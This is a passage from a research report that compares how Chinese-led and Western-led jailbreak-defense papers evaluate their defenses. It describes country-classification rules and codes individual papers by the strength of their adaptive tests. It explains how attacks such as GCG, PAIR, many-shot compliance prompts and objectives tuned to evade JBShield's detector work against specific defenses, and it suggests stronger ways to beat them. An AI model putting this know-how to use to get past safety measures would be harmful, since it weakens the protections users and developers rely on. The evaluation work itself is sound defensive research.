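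Lists of the most cited papers favor old papers and simple methods. SmoothLLM and perplexity filters appear in all four reviews, which must be partly because they are easy to run as points of comparison. Papers written in early 2023 could not have used GCG or PAIR, which did not exist yet, so a list full of early papers will show less demanding tests. On the other hand, well-known laboratories attract citations and can afford better tests. Taking the most cited papers from each year separately would remove most of the age effect but leave the advantage of fame. That advantage may differ between countries, because citations also depend on how widely people read a group's work.

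Adding Chinese-language journals would cover work that an English search misses. Correia and colleagues excluded very few of their 250 candidates for being in other languages, but they used English search terms, so the small number is little evidence of how much Chinese-language work exists. A search would need the Chinese terms for jailbreak (越狱) and adaptive attack (自适应攻击). Searching for 人工智能安全 would be too broad, because the phrase covers both AI safety and AI security, as *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains.

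No known survey in Chinese counts adaptive tests, so we can only guess whether including these Chinese journals would raise or lower the Chinese rate. The larger objection is that the comparison includes no similar Western journals. Chinese papers written partly for domestic readers would be compared with Western papers written for international conferences, so a difference could come from the type of publication. Anyone who does read these journals should report them as a separate group.

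The best way to choose papers for a full count would be to combine a keyword search of arXiv with the proceedings of the main conferences, remove duplicates, and draw papers at random within each year and kind of defense. The sample would also need to be large. If the true rates were 20% in one group and 40% in the other, by the usual formula a study would need about 80 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. None of the three smaller reviews contains 160 defense papers, even counting those from other countries, and many of Hong and colleagues' 272 papers are about attacks or datasets.

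### Rules for assigning a country

The rule for classifying a paper as Chinese or Western should depend on the reason for comparing the two groups. If the question is whether research environments differ in how they test defenses, the rule should go by where the authors work, because their supervisors, computing budgets and colleagues are there. Five rules are in common use or easy to propose. Four classify a paper by its authors' institutions, and the fifth classifies it by venue. The first four agree when all the authors work in one country, but they can disagree on papers with authors in more than one country, which are common in this field.

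The simplest rule is to assign each paper to the country of its first author's institution, so each paper gets exactly one. In machine learning, the first author has usually run most of the experiments and so had the most direct say in which attacks the paper includes. The rule's main weakness is that a student intern may do the work at a company abroad, with the company's computers and under its supervision, and still list their university first.

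The last author usually leads the group or supervised the project. Classifying a paper by its last author makes sense if supervisors pass their testing habits on to students. It is unreliable when the last author is a senior collaborator who had little role in the evaluation, or when the paper lists its authors alphabetically or by some other convention.

Counting a paper as Chinese if any author is affiliated with a Chinese institution identifies the most Chinese papers. But using the same rule for Western papers puts every joint Chinese-Western paper in both groups, and using it only for Chinese papers removes all joint papers from the Western group.

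Fractional counting divides each paper among countries according to its authors. If wᵢ is the share of paper i's authors who work in a country, and aᵢ is 1 when the paper reaches the chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, the country's rate is

R = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A paper with half its authors in China counts as half a Chinese paper in both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. This uses the whole author list and needs no decision about who led the work. But it gives someone who proofread the draft as much weight as the person who designed the attacks. Joint papers also add the same result to both groups, which brings the two rates closer together.

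Where a paper was published is a poor guide to whether it is Chinese or Western, because groups in Beijing and Boston submit to the same main international conferences. Venue only identifies papers in domestic journals, and a count of those would reflect the journals rather than Chinese and Western research as a whole.

An invented example shows how much the classification of joint Chinese-Western papers can matter. Suppose that 2 of 10 entirely Chinese papers, 4 of 10 entirely Western papers and 3 of 4 joint papers have an adaptive test. If the joint papers all count as Chinese, the rates are 5 of 14 (36%) for Chinese papers and 4 of 10 (40%) for Western ones. If they all count as Western, the rates are 2 of 10 (20%) and 7 of 14 (50%). If each joint paper counts as half Chinese and half Western, the rates are 29% and 46%. The gap therefore ranges from 4 to 30 percentage points, depending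 only on how the joint papers are classified.

### Concordia AI's rule

Concordia AI, an AI safety organization based in Beijing, has one of the few published methods for identifying Chinese work in this area. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The report's slides do not define "substantial" but refer readers to a guide in the accompanying database. Concordia AI found an average of 6 papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six, or roughly 130 papers. These cover every branch of safety research on advanced models, so jailbreak defenses can only be a small part of the total.

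To find the leading research groups, Concordia AI looked at each paper's last two or three authors, whom it calls "anchor" authors because they probably guided the work. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the previous edition, which used a much lower threshold.

Concordia AI's list includes groups that are Chinese only by location or only by ownership, which makes the two hard to separate. Microsoft Research Asia has an American parent company, but its main laboratory is in Beijing. The list also includes the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, a Chinese company, although the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States, according to a note beside the map of groups.

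Such a generous rule suits Concordia AI's purpose, which was to map Chinese activity and identify the people behind it, but it doesn't suit a comparison because an equally generous Western list would include many of the same papers, such as those from Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's American team. Also, on a paper with three authors, the anchor rule's "the final two or three" may be all of them.

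The rules described here come from the 2024 edition. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition and an interactive companion website on July 14, 2026.

### Three defenses under different rules

Gradient Cuff, Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding show where the rules give different answers. Gradient Cuff has three authors: the first and last are at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the other is at IBM Research in the United States. Self-Reminder has eight authors: three at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, two at Microsoft Research Asia, and one each at the University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua University and Sony AI. SafeDecoding has six authors: four at the University of Washington, one at Pennsylvania State University and one at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

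| Rule | Gradient Cuff | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's institution | Hong Kong | Hong Kong | United States |
| Last author's institution | Hong Kong | Mainland China by location, United States by ownership | United States |
| Any institution in mainland China | No | Yes | No |
| Any institution in mainland China or Hong Kong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fractional, by location | 2/3 Hong Kong, 1/3 United States | 1/2 mainland China, 3/8 Hong Kong, 1/8 Sony AI | All United States |
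| Venue | International conference (NeurIPS) | British journal (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) | International conference (ACL) |

Self-Reminder is the hardest paper to classify. Its first author worked in Hong Kong, its last author worked for Microsoft in Beijing, and no single place accounts for more than half of its authors. If Microsoft's two researchers count as American, mainland China's share of the authors falls from half to a quarter. In a small sample, three or four papers like this one could greatly change the gap between Chinese and Western papers, depending on the rule used to classify them.

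Hong Kong is hard to classify because it is part of China, but its universities teach and publish mainly in English and have close links with Western laboratories. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese research includes a University of Hong Kong professor's work. Counting Hong Kong with the mainland would add Gradient Cuff and Self-Reminder to the Chinese group, and counting it as Western would be hard to defend. Reporting it separately makes the samples somewhat smaller but lets readers combine the groups as they see fit.

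SafeDecoding shows why surnames can't replace any of these rules. All its authors work in the United States, but most have common Chinese surnames, so a program that sorted papers by surname would probably label it Chinese. American universities employ and train many researchers with Chinese surnames, some born in the United States and others from Taiwan, Singapore or mainland China. Surnames don't distinguish between these groups, and some romanized surnames are common in more than one country. Most importantly, surnames don't indicate which reviewers researchers face or which computers they can use, and these are the most plausible reasons for a difference in testing. A count by surname would put American-based researchers in the Chinese group and then attribute the result to China.

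The most workable default is to classify each paper by its first author's main institution, or the first one listed if there are several. A paper is Chinese-led if that institution is in mainland China, and Western-led if it is in North America, Europe or Australia. Company laboratories are classified by their location, so a paper whose first author works at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing is Chinese-led, and one whose first author works at ByteDance in California is Western-led. Papers led from elsewhere, such as Singapore or South Korea, belong to neither group. The coder should also record the last author's institution, because a gap between the groups that disappears when papers are classified by last author is weak evidence of a real difference.

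### The rule for the worked sample

The worked sample is much smaller than a full count would require. To be included, a paper must propose a defense against jailbreaks of text models and report how often attacks succeed with the defense in place. This excludes attack papers, benchmarks, watermarks, defenses for image or audio models, and papers that deal only with prompt injection. It also excludes papers on filters that report only how accurately the filter classifies harmful text, because that accuracy doesn't show whether the model would have given a harmful answer.

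Requiring papers to report attack success may leave out some of the weakest evaluations, since papers that measure only classification do less testing. If the excluded papers are more common in one group, the sample will understate the gap between the groups. Without the requirement, though, coders would be comparing papers designed to measure different things.

The two groups match roughly by year and by kind of defense. A paper's year should be that of its first public version. SelfDefend, for example, appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, when more published attacks were available to test against. If the conference version contains tests that the preprint lacked, the coder should record this, because the tests may be a response to reviewers.

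Matching papers by kind of defense matters because some kinds are easier to test at a given level. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of training defenses and 20% of filters reach the loose threshold. If training defenses make up 70% of one group's papers and 30% of the other's, and the rest are filters, the overall rates are 48% and 32%, a gap of 16 points even though both groups have the same rate for each kind of defense.

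Reviews classify the same defense differently, so the papers have to be matched using a single classification. Xu and colleagues put SmoothLLM among the filters that act on answers, Hong and colleagues group it with defenses that transform the input, and Correia and colleagues place it with methods that combine answers to several prompts. Xu and colleagues classify Circuit Breakers as a training defense, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a guardrail, even though the method changes the model's weights. The scheme used by Xu and colleagues is the most convenient here because it assigns each defense to a single stage. A defense that combines several methods is classified by the one its paper presents as the main contribution.

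A coder should choose papers without regard to what their authors tested, and finalize the list before reading how the attacks worked. To do this, the coder should use titles, abstracts and author pages, and check only whether a success rate appears. The coder may later replace a paper only if it turns out to break the inclusion rule, and should record both the old paper and the new one.

The sample is a nonrandom set of papers that are easy to find, and it leans toward well-known defenses and work in English. Its percentages therefore describe these papers and cannot be used to estimate the rate for all Chinese-led or Western-led defenses. A confidence interval would not fix this, because it accounts only for the chance variation in random sampling.

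## What defense papers led from China tested

Each of the four Chinese-led papers in the worked sample reports a test that its authors call adaptive, but these tests took very different amounts of work. Two teams ran published attacks unchanged with the defense in place, one team wrote four new prompts by hand, and one changed the objectives of three automatic searches.

Two of the papers come from Peking University. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put one or two example conversations before the user's message, each showing a refusal of a harmful request. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a computer search to find a short string of tokens that makes refusals more likely, and attach it to every message. In *Defending Large Language Models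 Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University tell the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and in a second version train it to do so. In the newest paper, *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) at Wuhan University check the model's activations for signs of a jailbreak and alter the activations if they find any.

The table also has one paper led from Hong Kong, *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023). It presents Self-Reminder, which surrounds the user's message with instructions to answer responsibly.

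| Paper | Led from | Kind of defense | Hardest test | Attacker's access and budget | Attack success, easier test → hardest test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Peking University | Prompt | GCG and AutoDAN, unchanged, with the defense in place | Weights; 100 steps | 4% → 75% (GCG on Vicuna-7B) | 2 |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Tsinghua University | Prompt, plus a trained version | Four prompts written against the defense | Text only; four prompts | 3.6% → 7.8% (all attacks on ChatGPT) | 3 |
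| Mo and colleagues | Peking University | Prompt | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, unchanged, with the defense known | Weights; 100 steps for GCG | 1% → 23% (GCG on Vicuna-7B) | 2 |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Wuhan University | Acts on activations | Three searches with changed objectives | Weights and activations; no stated budget | 2.6% → 2.7% (average over five models) | 4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Hong Kong | Prompt | Uncoded | Text only | 19.3% on fixed prompts (ChatGPT) | Open |

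In all four mainland papers, the first success rate in the abstract or introduction comes from an easier test than the one that determines the paper's level. Wei and colleagues, for instance, report in their introduction that GCG's success on Llama-2 fell from 21% to 0%, but that test used suffixes transferred from other models. When they used GCG to search for suffixes on the defended model itself, it succeeded 20% of the time. Anyone who coded these papers from their abstracts would misjudge both the level and the strength of the defense.

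Four papers are too few to represent Chinese defense research, and these four are not fully independent. Three people (Yichuan Mo, Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang) co-wrote both Peking University papers, so two rows partly reflect one group's habits. Three of the four defenses also work through the prompt, which makes it easy to run a search against them because the tester only has to leave the defensive text in the input. The newest paper first appeared in February 2025, so the sample doesn't cover practice since then, and none of the papers comes from a Chinese-language journal.

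The table leaves out three other candidates that remain uncoded. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, adjusts a small part of a model's internal state while the model runs. *SelfDefend* (2024), by researchers in Hong Kong and Singapore, adds a second model to guard the first. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), the Hong Kong detector, lists six attacks on two models. The attacks include GCG, PAIR and requests written in rarely used languages. This list isn't enough to assign the paper a level, because it doesn't show whether the attack searches ran with the detector in place.

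### Fixed prompts

All four mainland papers tested their defenses against more than fixed prompts. Self-Reminder's main evaluation is the clearest example of a fixed-prompt test.

Xie and colleagues began with 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website. They dropped two that needed editing by hand for each task, tried the rest on undefended ChatGPT, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. They combined each of these with ten harmful instructions, such as writing fake news or a blackmail letter, to make 580 test messages. They sent these messages to four models, with and without the reminder.

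| Model | Success without Self-Reminder | Success with Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder did little to protect Vicuna. Xie and colleagues think this is because Vicuna's training didn't emphasize human values, so the reminder had little to reinforce. That seems plausible, and it means the defense depends on refusal training that someone else has already done.

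The team excluded prompts that worked less than 20% of the time on ChatGPT, so the 67% reflects how the team chose the prompts as much as it reflects the model. Of the 58 prompts, 57 ask the model to play a character free of the usual rules, so a defense could do well on this set by resisting that one trick. Some of this was unavoidable because the team submitted the paper in May 2023, before GCG or PAIR existed.

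The prompts that still worked against Self-Reminder tended to give detailed instructions for a specific goal, or to ask the model not to add warnings or mention its responsibilities as an AI. Requests of the second kind directly contradict the reminder, though whoever wrote the prompts probably knew nothing about the defense. Someone who did know about it would presumably write more of these requests, and a fixed set of prompts can't show how well that would work.

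Xie and colleagues also test Self-Reminder against adaptive attacks. The paper's level depends on that evaluation, which has not been coded, so it would be wrong to put the paper at level 0 based only on the 580 messages.

The paper's country is also less clear than the table suggests. Yueqi Xie, in Hong Kong, and Jingwei Yi, at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, are joint first authors. The paper counts as Hong Kong's under the first-author rule only because Xie is listed first.

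The main evaluation of goal prioritization is also a fixed test, though a more varied one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 messages. Fifteen of the prompts use role-play. Others claim special privileges for the user, restrict the words the model may use, or disguise the question in an encoding such as Base64. Four are listed under "gradient attack", with a citation to the paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced GCG. The ethics statement describes all the jailbreak prompts as openly accessible, which means that these four are existing strings and the test is at level 0. A coder skimming for attack names could easily record them as a GCG search and assign level 1 or 2.

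With the defensive prompt, the attack success rate fell from 66.4% to 3.6% on ChatGPT and from 48.3% to 3.1% on GPT-4. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, it only fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Across the three sizes of Vicuna, the defense worked better on larger models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following the defender's instructions as well as an attacker's complicated ones.

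### Published attacks with the defense in place

Prompt Adversarial Tuning, the method of Mo and colleagues, uses GCG to build the defense. Training alternates between two searches on the same model. One search changes a 20-token attack suffix to make the model comply with 25 harmful requests. The other changes a 15-token defensive prefix to minimize

α · L(helpful answer to an ordinary question) + (1 − α) · L(refusal of an attacked request)

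where L is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the stated reply, as in GCG, and α sets the balance between usefulness and safety. After 100 rounds the team keeps the prefix.

This training doesn't count as an adaptive test. In each round, the attack adapts to the prefix, but the prefix is then updated against that attack. Under the definition by Athalye and colleagues, an evaluation has to fix the prefix first and then let the attacker adapt to it.

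In their main evaluation, Mo and colleagues keep the prefix secret from the attacker. They argue that developers can hide it, and that resistance to attackers who know everything is an ideal rather than a practical goal. Near the end of the paper, they give the attacker both the model's parameters and the defense. They test four attacks under both conditions. TAP, which is related to PAIR, explores several rewrites of a prompt at once and discards the weak ones.

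| Attack | Vicuna-7B: no defense | Prefix hidden | Prefix known | Llama-2-7B: no defense | Prefix hidden | Prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

On average, the four attacks succeeded about eleven times as often on Vicuna, and twelve times as often on Llama-2, when the attacker knew the prefix. Mo and colleagues compare the success rates in the "known" columns with those for no defense and conclude that the method is reliably robust. This comparison is fair but limited. The prefix did cut success by roughly two thirds, but the abstract gives a rate of "nearly 0%", and someone who read only the abstract would not expect an attacker who knows the prefix to succeed on a quarter of requests.

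The main evaluation most likely replayed prompts that PAIR had found on the undefended model, which is level 1. PAIR uses only the target's replies, so it has no direct use for the model's parameters or the text of the prefix. If it had queried the defended model in both tests, there would be no obvious reason for its success to rise from 1% to 21%. Mo and colleagues might instead have told PAIR's attacking model about the prefix in the later test. That would be a change made for this defense and would raise the paper to level 3, but they describe no such change.

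The attacks were also fairly weak. The appendix lists 100 rounds for GCG, where Zou and colleagues used 500. GCG succeeded against undefended Llama-2 36% of the time here, compared with 56% in the original work, and the shorter search may be part of the reason. The judges also differ between attacks. For GCG and AutoDAN, an attack counts as failed if the answer contains any phrase from a list that includes "Sorry", "As an" and "Hello", so a harmful answer with a friendly greeting counts as a success for the defense. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 scores the answer, and only a 10 counts as a successful attack. It is therefore safer to compare results within a row of the table than down a column.

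Mo and colleagues assume that the prefix is hidden. It meets one of the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a defender's secret, because it is easy to replace by rerunning the training. But Mo and colleagues also recommend using one prefix to protect many models, so a leak would affect all of them at once. They don't examine the other condition, whether a user could get the model to reveal its prefix.

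They didn't test the case in between, where an attacker has read the paper but doesn't have the prefix. That attacker could train several prefixes on the same open model and look for a suffix that beats all of them. This attack would treat the method as public and the particular prefix as the key, as in Kerckhoffs's principle. It would count as level 3, and its success rate could be anywhere between the rates in the hidden and known columns, which are far apart.

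Wei and colleagues found an even wider gap with their example refusals. They first ran GCG on other models for 100 steps and transferred the suffixes to Vicuna. Two example refusals cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 4%, a relative drop of 93%. They then ran GCG on Vicuna itself, with the examples in the input during the search, and success fell from 95% to 75%, a relative drop of 21%. The main difference between the two tests is where the search ran.

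| Model | GCG: no defense | GCG: two examples | AutoDAN: no defense | AutoDAN: two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 75% | 91% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38% | 20% | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen-7B | 63% | 24% | 55% | 23% |

AutoDAN refers to different attacks in the two Peking University papers. Wei and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that generates readable prompts, while Mo and colleagues describe a method that adds a readability term to a gradient search. A coder deciding whether a paper used several kinds of attack would have to check which AutoDAN it used.

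Wei and colleagues judged the answers more carefully. They used both a list of refusal phrases and a language model trained to recognize harmful answers, and had a person decide when the two disagreed. They also call their evaluation "fully adaptive" because the example refusals were present throughout the search. It is level 2 under the codebook because they ran GCG and AutoDAN unchanged. The evaluation by Mo and colleagues is level 2 for the same reason.

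Both papers could reasonably be given a higher code. GCG minimizes a loss that depends on everything in the model's input. When that input includes the defensive text, the gradients show how to overcome it, and the attacker needs to know the text to compute them. The gradients would give no such information about a separate filter. Level 2 is therefore a harder test for a prompt defense than for some other defenses, and it does use knowledge of the design. But level 3 requires a team to work out how its own method might fail and build an attack around that weakness, and neither team did so. Both papers therefore pass the loose threshold but fail the middle one. A coder who disagreed on this point would move half of the mainland sample to a higher code.

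Wei and colleagues came close to testing a tailored attack in another experiment. Their paper also proposes an attack that reverses the defense by filling the prompt with examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. They tested this attack on Vicuna while the defense supplied two example refusals. The attack succeeded 1% of the time with one harmful example, 36% with five and 56% with ten.

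This test exposes a real weakness, because a developer has to include every example refusal in every conversation, while an attacker needs to fill the prompt only once. It still doesn't reach level 3, because the team designed the attack for undefended models, where ten examples succeeded 87% of the time, and reused it unchanged. If they had adjusted the harmful examples to discredit the refusals that came before them, the test would have received a different code, and the success rate might well have been higher than 56%.

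### Four prompts against goal prioritization

Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote an attack for their own defense. It consists of four prompts, at least one of which is worded as a correction of an earlier mistake and tells the model to put the user's questions first. That instruction reverses the defense's priorities and would make little sense against a perplexity filter or a detector that reads activations, so the test belongs at level 3. Adding these prompts raised the average attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%, and the team concludes that the defense has "a significant degree of resilience".

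The paper describes this test in two sentences and doesn't explain how it combined the results of the four prompts. The reported rates strongly suggest that it counted each prompt's result as a separate trial. Eight of the 50 jailbreaks in the fixed set ask the model to play a single role, and combining them with the 20 questions gives 160 messages. The reported success rate for this group is 5.9%, and no whole number out of 160 rounds to that. If each message was tried with each of the four adaptive prompts, there would be 640 trials, and 38 successes out of 640 is 5.9%. The other seven groups fit the same pattern, and all eight groups together have 313 successes in 4,000 trials, or 7.8%.

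So the 7.8% is almost certainly an average over four prompts tried on each message. A real attacker could try all four and would need only one to work. If all four prompts worked on the same messages, this attacker would succeed on about 8% of messages. If each success came on a different message, the figure would be 313 out of 1,000, or 31%. The published numbers don't show where in this range the true rate falls, but it can't be below 7.8% and is probably a good deal higher.

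The judge adds more uncertainty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used a small classifier with a reported accuracy of about 96%, so its error rate is about as large as the 3.6% attack success rate it was used to measure. The defense did better than reported if most of the errors were harmless answers marked as harmful, and worse if most were harmful answers that the classifier missed.

The team reports the adaptive test only for ChatGPT, one of the models on which the defense worked best. Vicuna-7B still gave harmful answers to 35% of the fixed messages with the defense in place, and a tailored attack could have raised that rate considerably. The team reports no adaptive test for the trained version of the defense. On Llama-2-13B, attacks from the fixed set succeeded 6.6% of the time after training with goal priorities, compared with 20.3% after ordinary safety training.

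As far as the description shows, nobody revised the four prompts after seeing the replies. In an afternoon, an attacker could have read the replies to the failed attacks, worked out which part of the defensive prompt the model was following, and rewritten the attack. The defense also has the model write a short analysis of each request before answering, and removing this analysis raised the attack success rate on the fixed set from 3.6% to 10.5%. An attacker who had seen that result might focus on making the model's analysis come out wrong.

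This paper and the two from Peking University show that a higher level doesn't always mean a stronger test. Four handwritten prompts are rated 3, while 100 steps of guided search against a known defense are rated 2. The guided search was probably the harder test, but only the budget column gives any sign of that.

### JBShield's changed objectives

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues went furthest in testing against attackers who know the defense. Six of the ten authors, including the first and last, work at Wuhan University, and the others are in Buffalo, Xi'an and Hong Kong. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025 and is the only mainland paper of the four from a security conference.

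JBShield starts from the idea that a jailbreak produces two signals in a model's activations. The "toxic concept" shows that the model has recognized harmful content, and the "jailbreak concept" shows a push toward compliance. The team represents each concept as a direction in activation space. To find the toxic direction, they pair harmful prompts with ordinary ones, compute the difference in activations for each pair, and extract the main direction that the differences share. They find the jailbreak direction the same way, using jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

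When a new prompt x arrives, the detector computes two scores:

s_t = cos(e(x) − average ordinary prompt, v_t)

s_j = cos(e′(x) − average harmful prompt, v_j)

Here e(x) and e′(x) are the activations at the last token in two chosen layers, and v_t and v_j are the toxic and jailbreak directions. Each score measures how closely the difference between the prompt's activations and the average aligns with one of these directions. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. JBShield then adds some of the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts some of the jailbreak direction, to strengthen the model's representation of harm and make it less likely to comply.

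The main evaluation already goes beyond fixed prompts. The team tested nine attacks on five open models. For four of the attacks, including translation into Zulu and Base64 encoding, they used prompts they had collected in advance. For the other five, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they treated the defended model as a new target and generated 50 new prompts per attack, which is level 2. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2.6% (2% in the abstract).

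For each attack, the team calibrated the detector on 30 examples of that same attack, which favors the defense. A developer can do this for known jailbreaks but not for new ones. When the team calibrated on one attack and tested on another on Mistral-7B, accuracy usually stayed above 84%. The exception was Puzzler, an attack that hints at its request without stating it. There the F1 score, which accounts for both missed jailbreaks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.2.

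For the adaptive test, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues changed the objectives of GCG, AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer, which has a language model mutate jailbreak templates written by people. The new objectives also reward a prompt for weakening the toxic concept and strengthening the jailbreak concept. The paper gives no formula. In the notation above, the description corresponds to minimizing something like

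L(x) + a·s_t(x) − b·s_j(x)

where L is the original attack's loss, and a and b are weights that the attacker has to choose. The team generated 50 prompts for each model. Their results for the original GCG and AutoDAN, run against the same defense, make a useful comparison.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, changed | AutoDAN, original | AutoDAN, changed | LLM-Fuzzer, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
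| Mistral-7B | 36% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the changed attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The paper's text gives average success rates over all five models of 0.4% for AutoDAN, 4.0% for GCG and 0.4% for LLM-Fuzzer. The AutoDAN figure must be an error, because the paper's table shows 18% on one model and zero on the other four, which averages to 3.6%. With that correction, the average over all three attacks is 2.7%.

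The more serious problem is that adapting GCG to the defense made it less effective on the two models where the original had done best. Its success rate fell from 36% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 18% to 0% on Vicuna-7B. As with GuardrailAgent, a sensible attacker would keep the original attack where it worked better. The best attacker in this paper therefore succeeds on at least 36% of requests to Mistral-7B, and the 14% is evidence only that GCG was poorly adapted.

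The changed objective may itself be the cause. The detector flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker can escape by lowering either one. Strengthening the jailbreak concept raises s_j, which does nothing to avoid detection. It could help the model comply despite the mitigation, but the mitigation starts only after the detector has flagged the prompt. A more natural attack would lower only the score that was easier to lower. Extra terms also compete with the main loss, so bad values for a and b can make an otherwise successful search fail. The paper doesn't report which values the team tried or how many steps the searches ran.

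Two other explanations are possible. The caption of the adaptive results table names JBShield's detector, while the text describes attacks on its mitigation. If the team counted an attack as a failure whenever the detector flagged it, they held the adaptive attacks to a stricter standard than the original ones. GCG's results also seem to vary a lot between runs. In another experiment, the team removed one half of the mitigation at a time, which should help the attacker. GCG succeeded 20% of the time on Mistral-7B with either half missing, but 36% of the time against the complete defense. With that much variation, a single run of 50 prompts is weak evidence for any particular rate.

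The zeros are uncertain for the same reason. An attack that fails in all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, by the usual 95% limit. These results show that the searches didn't work well on Llama-3-8B, but they don't rule out success by an attacker who can make a few dozen attempts at each request. They are even weaker evidence that the defense would stop an attacker with a better objective.

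Adapting an attack to the defense could make it more effective. The original AutoDAN never succeeded against JBShield on any model, but the adapted version succeeded on 18% of requests to Vicuna-7B.

Under the codebook, the paper reaches level 4. It tests tailored attacks from two of the families that Nasr and colleagues distinguish. GCG follows gradients, while AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer mutate and select prompts. A coder who also required a stated budget would assign level 3, which would change the count only at the strict threshold. As reported, this is the most demanding test of the four by a clear margin.

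## What defense papers led from Western institutions tested

Four Western-led papers in the worked sample have a level and meet the inclusion rule. In two, the authors built an attack for the defense they were testing. In the other two, the authors ran published attacks with the defense in place.

Both tailored attacks date from autumn 2023. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by nine researchers at the University of Maryland and one at New York University, examines simple protections borrowed from image classification, mainly the perplexity filter. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Pennsylvania, proposes garbling several copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote. The other two papers are newer. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024),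 from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses a computer search to find a defensive suffix, a method called RPO. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

Two more papers are in the table but can't be counted yet. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), written by five researchers at Harvard and one at Maryland, proposed erase-and-check, a filter with a mathematical guarantee. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), led from the University of Washington, used a safety-trained model to steer the first words of each answer.

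| Paper | Led from | Kind of defense | Hardest test | Attacker's access and budget | Attack success, easier test → hardest test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* | University of Maryland | Filter, plus others | GCG with a perplexity penalty and shorter suffixes | Weights of model and filter; 513,000 model evaluations | 0% → 32% of suffixes pass the stricter filter | 3 |
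| Robey and colleagues | University of Pennsylvania | Filter | GCG on a stand-in built for the defense | Weights | Below 1% → no higher (GCG) | 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | University of Illinois | Prompt | GCG and PAIR, unchanged, with the defense in place | Weights; 500 steps for GCG | 16% → 20% (PAIR on Vicuna) | 2 |
| Zou, Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan AI (company) | Training | Published attacks, including a search over the model's input numbers | Weights and activations | 6.8% → 15.7% (handwritten prompts → input search, Mistral-7B) | 2, provisional |
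| Kumar and colleagues | Harvard University | Filter with a certificate | GCG aimed at part of the defense | Weights of the filter | Detection rates only | 1 or 3, outside the count |
| Xu, Jiang and colleagues | University of Washington | Acts while the model writes | Uncoded | Uncoded | Uncoded | Open |

Erase-and-check does not meet the inclusion rule because Kumar and colleagues report how often the filter detects an attacked prompt, but not whether a model would have answered it. It stays in the table because no other defense there has a comparable certificate.

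The papers that could be counted come from unusual teams, since probably few groups that publish defenses have also invented a standard attack. All four SmoothLLM authors had also worked on the PAIR attack, and three of the four inventors of the GCG attack worked on the Circuit Breakers defense.

The newest paper with a level first appeared in June 2024, so the table doesn't show Western practice since then. It omits two Anthropic papers, from 2025 and 2026, that haven't been coded. Uber's Persona Guardrail is recent and has a level 3 test, but it is meant to keep agents to their assigned jobs and doesn't clearly fit the inclusion rule.

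### Attacking a perplexity filter

A prompt of n tokens passes the Maryland team's perplexity filter if

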